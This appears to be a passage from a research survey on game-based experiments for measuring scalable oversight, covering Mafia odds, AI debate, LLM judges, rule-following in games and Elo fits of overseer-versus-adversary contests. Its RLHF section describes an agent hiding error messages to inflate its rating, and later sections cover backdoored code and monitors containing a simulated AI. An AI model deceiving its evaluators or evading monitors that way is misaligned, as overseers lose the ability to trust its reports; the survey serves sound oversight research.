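Braverman and colleagues proved that the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia's size is of the order of √*R*. The mafia almost certainly wins if it is many times larger than √*R*, and almost certainly loses if it is a small fraction of √*R*. Part of the proof tracks *M*(*M* − 1)/*R*, whose expected value stays the same from round to round. When *M* is proportional to √*R*, this quantity starts at about the same value in a town of any size. In their simulations, the mafia won half its games when *M* was about 0.643√*R*, or about 64 players in 10,000.

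*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) objects that the theorem does not guarantee the square-root result, but the objection fails because its counterexample uses limits that change with *R*, while the theorem requires limits that depend only on the ratio of *M* to √*R*. Yao's proposed upper bound also fails for a game with three players and one mafia member, where the mafia wins two times in three but the bound allows at most 58%.

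For the group sizes an experiment would use, the exact values matter more than the theorem. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, shows that the mafia's chance depends strongly on whether the number of players is odd or even. With one mafia member, going from four players to nine raises the mafia's chance from 37.5% to 40.6%, although all five newcomers are citizens. The formula above gives these chances for larger mafias:

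| Players | 1 mafia member | 2 mafia members | 3 mafia members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41% | 70% | 89% |
| 10 | 25% | 49% | 71% |
| 20 | 18% | 35% | 52% |
| 21 | 27% | 49% | 67% |

In a nine-player game with two mafia members, the mafia is the clear favourite. Adding one citizen makes the odds even, but increasing the group from 10 players to 21 then barely changes them. An experimenter who wants to adjust the balance in small steps should therefore keep the number of players always odd or always even.

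Knowing even a few roles for certain has a much larger effect. Braverman and colleagues consider a game in which one citizen is a detective, who learns one player's role each night. They prove that in a large town the mafia then needs a fixed fraction of all the players, rather than a multiple of √*R*, to keep a comparable chance of winning. The detective helps most by identifying citizens. In the strategy they describe, the detective secretly sends a list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it and then asks the town to eliminate the detective, which proves that the list is genuine. The people on the list can then coordinate their votes, as the mafia does. An overseer that faces many agents might likewise gain more from knowing that a few are honest than from catching a few that are not.

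All these numbers rest on the assumption that conversation reveals no hidden information. Language models talk when they play Mafia, so their win rates may differ greatly from those in the table.

### Six pixels of a digit

So far the overseer has had to judge from its own view, but it can do better if the agents can show it some of what it is missing. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, base their model of this situation on an experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate for AI systems more capable than people, but most systems at the time were weaker than people, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of more ability.

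In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw nothing at first. One program had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one bright pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the judge then chose the digit that fitted the pixels better. The programs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The researchers had trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and did not change it during the debates.

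| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed to a digit | Honest side wins, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without a commitment, the liar wins whenever the judge picks any wrong digit. When the liar has to name its digit first, the honest debater can choose pixels that count against that claim. Even then, the comparison with the unaided judge is fairly strict, because the honest debater was credited with an image only if it could beat all nine wrong digits. The debaters also searched 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so the liar was close to the best possible opponent.

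The remaining errors show that it matters which facts the rules let the debaters reveal. In most successful lies, the dishonest debater passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for instance a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by pointing to a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels.

### Debates about hidden features

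Kovařík and Carey generalise the pixel experiment into feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is about the value of some function of those features. Both debaters see every feature and give an answer, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates on the revealed features to reach an estimate. A debater scores better the closer its answer is to that estimate relative to its opponent's. Debaters can't lie about a feature, on the assumption that the judge could check it. The judge also treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, which a careful human judge would not do.

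If each debater can reveal *N* features and the answer depends on at most *N*, either debater can reveal all the relevant ones alone, so the truth wins. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the debate can fail. Suppose the question is whether three switches are all on. They are, but the judge knows only that each is on with probability ½, and so starts with a probability of 1/8 that all three are. The honest debater reveals switches, while the opponent needs no counterargument and simply reveals irrelevant features. If each side can reveal one feature, the judge's probability rises to 1/4. With two features each it rises to 1/2, and only with three does the judge become certain.

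On some questions, the judge learns nothing useful until the very end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until it has seen every switch, for the same reason that a perfect Nim player fails when the heap of 7 is covered. If switches are usually off, the judge becomes confident too early and changes its mind each time a debater shows another switch that is on, so whoever speaks last has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest running debates in both speaking orders, since a large difference between the results is a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth. A small difference is less informative. In the three-switch example, the order makes no difference, and the judge can still be badly wrong.

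Debate works better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence for or against a yes-or-no answer. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds, so speaking order doesn't matter and each side should present its strongest evidence. Suppose the odds start even, one fact multiplies the odds of "yes" by eight, and five facts each halve them. Together, the six facts give odds of 8 to 32, so the correct probability of "yes" is 20%.

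| Facts revealed by each side | Judge's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% |

A short debate favours the side with one strong argument over the side with many weak ones. In general, the judge's final error, in log-odds, is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides left unused. An experimenter can therefore set the size and direction of the error by choosing how to divide the evidence and when to stop the debate.

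Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge with limited bandwidth, who learns only one binary digit of one feature from each argument. They assume that each feature in the list matters at most half as much as the one before it, and that the answer can vary by at most *L*. After *N* arguments per side, the error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With *L* = 1, the error is at most 1/4 after four arguments per side, 1/8 after nine and about 0.001 after 100. The judge can get close to the truth without learning any feature completely, but only because a few features largely determine the answer. The three switches matter equally, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

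### Training on what the evaluator can see

If an overseer's verdicts also train the agent, the agent can learn to exploit what the overseer cannot see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent learns to behave in ways that people rate highly. They compare the true score of the agent's behaviour with the score it appears to have, given what the evaluator sees and believes. They define two failures, each relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

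- In deceptive inflation, the agent raises its apparent score and also increases the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it.
- In overjustification, the agent reduces the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it, but its true score falls.

They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, an agent whose behaviour looks best but is not truly best must show at least one of these failures.

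In their main example, an agent installs drivers on a computer, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also hide the error message from a failed attempt, but it loses another point if it does. The evaluator reads only the log, so if the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

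Suppose the second installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or failure. Now suppose it works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means the installation failed.

| Agent's behaviour | True score, trusting evaluator | Apparent score, trusting evaluator | True score, suspicious evaluator | Apparent score, suspicious evaluator |
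|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The trusting evaluator gives hiding errors the highest score, although trying openly is actually best. When the attempt succeeds, the log shows 11 points in total. When it fails, the evaluator averages the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure, which gives −2. The apparent score is therefore 4.5, and training rewards deceptive inflation.

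With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop after the drivers. But the evaluator would take the silent log for a cover-up, so the agent openly makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This is called overjustification, and the agent loses 3.5 points by doing it.

Making the evaluator more suspicious solves only the first problem, where trying openly looks best once the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, hiding errors looks better than stopping at any level of suspicion, because it produces the same silent log as stopping when the attempt fails and a visible success when it works.

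Lang and colleagues confirmed these two outcomes by training agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. Giving the learning system information about what the evaluator could see and how it interpreted silence then led to the best behaviour in three of four test settings, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify its true preferences. A game version could let the agent make some moves on squares that the overseer can't see, and use exact values to sort the overseer's mistakes into overestimates and underestimates.

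### Judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues tested how much missing information matters for language models that judge real text. They gave the same judge the same prompt with and without the material that the text had to be consistent with. In one case, an assistant looked up three passages and answered that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

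The study covers seven public datasets. In one, people had labelled whether a source document supports each claim. Kumar and colleagues scored three judges on it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Adding the source raised the score by about 0.2, while changing the judge moved it by about 0.02, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more. On a dataset of answers written from retrieved passages, the best judge without the source scored 0.217 on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. A mid-priced judge with the source scored 0.336.

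Three judges cover only a narrow range of ability, and Kumar and colleagues say the similar scores without the source don't prove a ceiling. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory before the runs were wrong, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

A judge that lacks information can also make a system's answers worse when the system acts on its feedback. In a test of instruction following, models' first answers satisfied 84% of the requirements in their instructions. When the models revised those answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70%. Asking them to revise without feedback raised it from 84% to 87%, and giving them an exact list of their failures raised it to 90%. Few real judges would lack the whole task, but the harm was nearly as large when the judge saw the user's request and lacked only the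 requirements.

When the judge saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors that it found with the full source. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge none, 63% or all of an instruction's requirements, the net effect of its feedback went from −0.120 to +0.042 and then to +0.048, so the last 37% of the requirements added almost nothing. A game experiment that reveals hidden facts in equal steps may therefore change the capability gap by very unequal amounts, and the experimenter should measure the overseer's accuracy at each step.

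## Checking that the settings affect language models as intended

A search program applies the rules without error and always knows where every piece stands. Its mistakes come from the limits on its search or from a poor evaluation. A language model that plays the same game through text can also misread a rule, lose track of the board, or write its move in a form the game software cannot read. A larger board may make any of these errors more likely, so a setting that widens the gap between two search programs may have a quite different effect on two language models. In *ChessArena* (2026), some of the 13 language models tested lost at chess to an opponent that moved at random, which even a very shallow search would beat.

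Language models also have no direct equivalent of a search limit. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes them as relying on pattern recognition instead of brute-force calculation. The closest setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before it answers. In Rada and Lisý's tests, raising it from low to high increased GPT-5 nano's share of optimal tic-tac-toe moves from 73% to 88%, with about seven times as much output. But more effort may not make a model look further ahead. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses models' written reasoning to reconstruct the lines of play they considered. The models looked less far ahead than people do, and those that searched more did better mainly because they considered more first moves. Lowering an overseer's reasoning effort may therefore reduce the number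 of moves it considers more than how far ahead it looks.

When models do look ahead, they often lose track of the board. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) gave 12 models a tool for trying out lines of play on a copy of a Chinese chess board, with the model supplying the moves for both sides. The models' one-ply lines were legal 96% of the time, but only 37% of their lines of five to eight plies were legal throughout.

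### Following the rules of 35 games

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, February 2026) tests rule-following separately from strategy in four older models. It uses 35 games whose rules are written as logical statements in a formal language. Software can apply these rules exactly, which provides the ground truth. The table shows how often each model's answer was correct in every detail.

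| Model | Give the position after one move | List every legal move | Give the position after five moves from the start | Choose five legal moves and give the resulting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 84% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 69% | 59% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 71% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 14% | 13% | 10% |

These scores show how often a model would be reasoning about the wrong position before it considered strategy. They don't directly measure how well the models play, because no task required choosing a good move.

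Świechowski and colleagues then compared the scores with 40 structural features of the games. The success of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, correlated most strongly with maximum rule depth (−0.53), the number of layers of rules needed to work out the next position. For example, a rule about completed lines may depend on a rule about columns, which depends on the contents of each cell. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success correlated most strongly with the number of rules (−0.60), and Llama did best in games where nothing is ever removed from the board (a correlation of 0.71).

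The feature closest to board size is the average number of facts needed to describe a position. It had almost no correlation with Gemini 2.5 Pro's success (0.05) but a moderate negative correlation with GPT-OSS's (−0.41). If GPT-OSS were overseeing Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger board might widen the gap simply because the overseer lost track of the board. Deeper rules might narrow the gap, since their correlation with GPT-OSS's success was only −0.32.

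These correlations are better for choosing what to test than for predicting the size of an effect. With 35 games, the 95% interval around −0.53 runs from about −0.24 to −0.73, and it doesn't account for −0.53 being the strongest result from 40 features. Several of the games are also closely related, including five versions of checkers. Świechowski and colleagues call for families of games with adjustable parameters, so that researchers can study each source of difficulty separately.

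### Why small checkers boards looked harder

The checkers games show how a size setting can be misleading. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on standard checkers and two smaller versions.

| Task | Standard | Small | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one move, given the current position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every legal move | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Position after one move from the start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
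| Position after ten moves from the start | 60% | 5% | 5% |

Something about the starting position seems to explain why the model did much worse in the ten-move checkers simulations on smaller boards. It found legal moves more easily on those boards, and it already failed after a single move from the start. An experimenter who ran only the ten-move simulations would conclude that shrinking the board makes checkers much harder.

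In the small versions, the starting position includes facts about the white squares, which checkers never uses. The rules for the next position recreate only the black squares, and in this formal language any fact the rules do not recreate stops being true. The white squares should therefore disappear from the description after the first move, but the models often left them in. Gemini's one-move answers overlapped with the correct ones by just over half, about what we would expect if it had kept all the white squares.

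The error does not affect who wins, and a model that made it could still play perfectly. The smaller versions' rules are also no simpler than those of standard checkers, with 45 rules for the next position against 43 and a maximum depth of four against three. Their low scores therefore count as evidence that deep rules are difficult, even though leftover facts caused them. Including these scores changes the overall result only slightly. The correlation, recalculated from the published scores on the four tasks, is about −0.57 with the two games and −0.52 without them.

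Formatting errors can distort the results just as badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate at simulating the game battlebrushes was 90% for one move, 5% for two and 90% for ten. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model repeatedly identified all the right facts but misplaced the brackets, and they gave zero to any answer the software could not read. Someone who tested only one and two moves could have mistaken the drop for a loss of ability.

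Chai and colleagues found a similar problem in their own experiment, which hid the board instead of resizing it. Their models had to win Chinese chess endgames in which they could force checkmate. In one version, the model saw the updated board every turn and could use a tool to try out moves. In the other, it saw the board once and had to follow the moves from memory. The average success rate fell from 4.2% to 1.8%, which looks like the effect of an information gap.

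However, the version without board updates also had a different prompt, which described the normal opening position even though the game began in an endgame. About 70% of the illegal first moves in that version would have been legal from the normal opening. Chai and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same prompt throughout, using positions that the two strongest models had previously won.

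| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board updates and tools | 48% | 40% |
| Neither, same prompt | 42% | 38% |
| Neither, original prompt | 20% | 10% |

For these models and positions, most of the drop came from the prompt and the feedback, not from hiding the board. Chai and colleagues advise changing what the model can see or do one thing at a time.

### Disguised games

Language models' training data includes a lot of text about tic-tac-toe, Nim and chess. A model may therefore play the standard version of a game well from memory but play badly on a variant that is no harder for search programs. Disguising a game by changing its description but not its game tree can help detect this.

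Rada and Lisý tested disguises with PlyBench, a system for running and scoring games between language models and other players, which they described in August 2026. In one disguise of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
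| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Taking 2 is therefore the same as opening in a corner, and 5 is the centre reply that keeps the game drawn. A harder disguise adds five to every number, so the winning total becomes 30. Another presents the game as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

The table shows the percentage of moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. The Nim column refers to the version in which taking the last counter loses.

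| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Numbers plus five | River story | Nim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rada and Lisý conclude that performance was largely stable across disguises. That was true of the strongest models, but the exceptions matter for an oversight experiment. If Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were the overseer and GPT-5.4 the agent, the gap between them would be 2.5 percentage points in ordinary tic-tac-toe, 0.4 when the numbers are five higher and 28.8 in the river story. The game tree is the same in all three, so the description alone can create most of a capability gap.

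Renaming the parts of a game can have the same effect. When Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in their rules with random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on five-move simulations fell from 73% to 64%, while GPT-OSS's fell from 39% to 8%. The gap between the two models grew from 35 to 56 percentage points. Unrelated dictionary words lowered success even more, perhaps because their usual meanings interfered.

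A model can still recognise a disguised game. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 83% of its reasoning summaries under every disguise. But models didn't always need to recognise the game to play it well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only 26% of summaries when the numbers were five higher, yet 99% of its moves were optimal.

A game that is hard for trained networks may not be hard for language models. Nim was very hard for self-play networks to learn as the number of heaps grew, but it was easier than tic-tac-toe for most of the language models. Rada and Lisý suggest that applying a known formula is easier for language models than keeping track of threats on a board.

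Connect Four was much harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their games against a Monte Carlo tree search program that ran 5,000 simulations per move. They made about ten moves on average before losing, while perfect play by both sides lasts 41 plies. All three won every game against a random opponent. Ten losses in ten games are compatible with a win rate of up to about 28%, and the matches do not show which of the three models is strongest. To measure a gap, an experimenter would need opponents stronger than the random player but weaker than the search program.

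### Chess and poker rank models differently

An experimenter who picks a generally weak model as overseer and a generally strong one as agent might assume that the stronger model is also better at the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) provides a check on that assumption for models available in February 2026. In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands, and the score is the average number of big blinds (a standard bet size) won per 100 hands.

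| Model | Chess rating | 95% interval | Poker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217 to 1428 | −15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849 to 1018 | +47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425 to 603 | −95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163 to 323 | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | Fixed | −10 |

The chess scale sets the lowest-rated model to zero, so its ratings are not comparable with human ratings. Based on their ratings, GPT-5 mini, a small model, should score about 84% against the much larger Claude Opus 4.5. In poker, Claude Opus 4.5 made a profit and GPT-5 mini lost more than any other model. If one of these two oversaw the other, the overseer would be the stronger player at one game and the weaker player at the other. General ability therefore doesn't determine skill at a particular game, even if the two are related on average, as in the model that Engels and colleagues fitted.

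The chess ratings also combine strategy with rule-following. The models received the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro Preview needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Longer games may therefore widen the gap between these models partly because the weaker one loses track of the board.

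Memorised openings seem to explain little of the difference. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started games from 20 popular openings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1253, GPT-5.2 was rated 889 and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 252, all close to their original ratings.

A single rating may describe a model's skill less well in small games than in chess. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, looked for loops of wins, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Among 20 older models, the largest loop contained 19 models at tic-tac-toe but only six at chess. Each pair met only once per tournament, so chance and the advantage of moving first could have produced many of these loops. Still, it is safer to measure the gap between the chosen overseer and agent directly than to calculate it from their league-table ratings.

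Newer models do not always score higher than older ones. In the Chinese chess endgames, which Chai and colleagues published in October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 won 9.0%. On a measure of how well models keep track of a chessboard, ChessBench (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 0.915, GPT-5.5 at 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 at 0.764. These results may not hold for later versions, so the experimenter should record the exact version of each model and repeat the pilot whenever it changes.

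### A pilot procedure

Suppose the experimenter wants to use Connect Four positions with exact labels and to control the gap through the number of plies to a forced win. There is some reason to expect this to work, since in the chess endgames that Chai and colleagues used, the models' average success rate fell from 11.1% when checkmate was five plies away to 1.8% when it was 11 plies away. But that result doesn't measure the gap between two models, which the experimenter can measure in a pilot before introducing any oversight method.

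1. Check that both models understand the rules. Ask each to list the legal moves and give the position after one move, and read through the failures by hand. If most of them have a single cause, such as leftover white squares, correct the description or the scoring.

2. Disguise the game in at least two ways, and give both models the same disguise at every setting. The change in the gap between disguises also shows how much the wording alone can do. If rewording the rules moves the gap by 20 points, a ten-point change from a new setting isn't convincing.

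3. Change one setting at a time. The prompt, the board format, the available tools and the reasoning effort should stay the same, and it is worth comparing the full text of the prompts line by line. Here, the experimenter would match positions by the number of discs and legal moves, so that only the distance to the win differs.

4. Record illegal and unreadable moves separately. Suppose an overseer answers 100 questions at each of two settings. At the first it gives 76 correct answers and five illegal ones, and at the second 56 correct and 30 illegal. Its overall accuracy falls by 20 points, but its accuracy on legal answers is 80% both times. The illegal answers may have come from the hardest positions, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a list of legal moves in the prompt. If the drop disappears, the setting was mainly affecting rule-following.

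5. Correct for guessing. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small trained model chose the best move 89% of the time when it had at most two legal moves and 64% of the time when it had five or more. Most of this apparent effect of branching came from the better odds of guessing right. If *a* is the accuracy and *c* the accuracy of random choice, the corrected score is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With one correct move, 60% accuracy among two options and 36% among five both give a corrected score of 20%.

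6. Confirm that the gap moves in the expected direction. The experimenter should write down the prediction first, for example that the agent's lead will grow as the distance to the win increases from three plies to seven, and then test it at three or more distances under each disguise. A small pilot can easily mislead. If both models are right about 70% of the time, 100 positions per model at each setting leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the change in the gap. With 400 positions the margin is about nine.

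If the gap widens under one disguise and narrows under another, the setting is not yet controlling the gap as intended. The experimenter can then use the legal-move and next-position tests from the first step to check whether either model is losing track of the game. If both models pass at every distance from the win, distance is probably a poor control for that pair, and the experimenter should try another setting.

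## Measuring the gap and its effect on oversight

Once a pilot shows that a setting changes the gap in the expected direction, the experimenter has to measure the gap and the overseer's success. Playing strength is the easiest to measure, but the experimenter also needs to measure how accurately each side judges positions, and how often the overseer reaches the right verdict when an agent is trying to influence it.

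### Playing, judging and overseeing

A match in which the overseer and the agent each start half the games measures their relative playing strength. If the agent scores a share *s* of the points, its lead is 400 log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) Elo, so a score of 75% means a lead of 191 points. With 200 games and no draws, the margin of error on that score is about six percentage points, so the lead could be roughly 140 to 250 points.

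To measure how well the overseer and the agent judge positions, the experimenter shows both the same positions without any advice, asks who is winning and compares their answers with the exact values. The gap is the difference in their accuracy.

A very strong player can badly misjudge certain positions. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive capture. An overseer with KataGo's rating would have confidently approved those losing positions.

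Oversight success is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on how often the agent is honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a judge that believes whatever the agent tells it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so this judge would have been over 90% accurate without checking anything.

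They propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives a wrong answer after an agent has argued for that one. The agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, it is zero. (In practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a similar score without logarithms, which become infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero.)

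Accuracy can rank these two judges in the wrong order. If the agent is honest 95% of the time, the judge that believes everything is right 95% of the time, while the more careful judge is right only 78% of the time. When half the arguments are honest, the credulous judge's accuracy falls to 50% and the careful judge's to 60%. A game experiment should therefore assign the agent a true claim in half the trials and a false one in the rest, and report the overseer's acceptance rate for each.

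### From a win matrix to a predicted oversight rate

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and an adversary that tries to defeat it. Each model plays overseer against every model as adversary, and the overseer's share of wins in each pairing fills one cell of a table called a win matrix. They then fit two Elo ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as adversary, so that the predicted win rates match the whole table as closely as possible.

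Suppose three invented models, Small, Medium and Large, have general ability ratings of 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300. The overseer wins this often:

| Overseer | Against Small | Against Medium | Against Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| Medium | 70% | 57% | 43% |
| Large | 76% | 64% | 50% |

Inverting the formula converts each win rate into a rating difference. A win rate of 64% means the overseer is rated 100 points above the agent, 50% means their ratings are equal, and 36% means the overseer is rated 100 points below. Because the table is so regular, averaging the differences along each row and down each column is enough to recover the ratings. Small's rating as an overseer is set to zero.

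| Model | General ability | Rating as overseer | Rating as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,100 | 0 | −100 |
| Medium | 1,200 | 50 | 0 |
| Large | 1,300 | 100 | 100 |

When Small oversees Large, the gap in general ability is 200 points but the gap in this game is only 100.

Suppose the experimenter wants to predict how well Small would oversee a new model with a general rating of 1,500. In the table, a model's rating as an adversary rises by one point for each point of general rating. If that continues, the new model's rating as an adversary will be 300, and Small should win 1/(1 + 10^0.75), or 15%, of the time. Using the 400-point gap in general ratings instead would give 9%.

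Real tables of win rates are noisier. Engels and colleagues played 50 games for each pair in one of their contests. At a true win rate of 50%, that gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points, or about 100 rating points, either way. Fitting all the cells together reduces this error, but any remaining error in the slope affects predictions more the further they are from the tested models.

### Skill that levels off at both ends

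The prediction for the new model assumed that skill keeps rising in a straight line. Engels and colleagues expect this only in the middle of the range. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. For general ability *g*, they model the rating in the game as

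- *E*(low), if *g* is at or below *g*₁
- *E*(low) + α(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*(high), if *g* is at or above *g*₂

where *E*(low) and *E*(high) are the ratings on the two flat parts and α is the slope of the rising part. They call this a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks that is flat and then rises.

With this shape, the same difference in general ability can produce different gaps in game skill. Suppose skill starts to rise at 1,000, levels off at 1,400 and has a slope of 1.5. Two models rated 1,100 and 1,300 are 300 points apart in the game. Models rated 1,300 and 1,500 are 150 points apart, and models rated 1,500 and 1,700 have equal skill. Larger Hex boards produced a similar pattern, with the gap opening and then closing.

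Engels and colleagues tested this model on the counting game. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The models' ratings in the game showed all three phases, not only the plateau at the top. They also report that the strongest models had higher ratings when they moved first, as expected in a game that the first player can always win.

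Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect how much people like a model's style. The test is therefore better evidence for the curve's general shape than for any particular value of *g*₁ or α.

### Slopes in four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then applied the method to four games. In Mafia, five villagers are the overseers, who try to identify one mafia member. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. Backdoor Code involves hidden flaws in computer code, and in Wargames a monitor tries to contain a simulated AI. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the adversary is 400 points above the starting overseer in general ability.

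| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability grows | Adversary's rating as general ability grows | Estimated oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rate depends on both the slopes and how far ahead the adversary starts. This is why Wargames has the lowest success rate despite having one of the better combinations of slopes. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight methods that give the overseer an advantage at equal ability as well as a steeper slope.

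The Debate row comes from a set of trick questions. Two other sets gave similar slopes, but on a fourth, made up of yes-or-no reading questions, both ratings were mostly flat. The slope therefore depends on the questions as well as on the oversight method.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary's steep slope mostly measures programming ability. Stronger models more often produced code that worked as the game required, but the flaws in their working code were no harder for the overseer to detect. The overseers also did reasonably well within the tested range, since even the strongest adversaries did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers.

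A judge in Debate who picks a side at random is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The pilot's correction for guessing reduces it to 3.4%.

Engels and colleagues' claim that random players almost never win the other three games seems wrong for Mafia. If the group eliminates a random player each day and the mafia wins when one villager is left, the villagers win 37.5% of games that start with a vote and 46.7% of games that start with a night. The estimate of 13.5% is far below both. Perhaps a strong mafia member talks weaker villagers into voting each other out, or perhaps the fitted lines are inaccurate at such a large gap.

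The second possibility deserves some weight because the models listed in the project's online summary have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377. No two of them are 400 points apart, so all four success rates are extrapolations. When the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the starting overseer's ability, so a 400-point gap between two weak models may have a different effect from one between two strong models.

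### Overseeing in several steps

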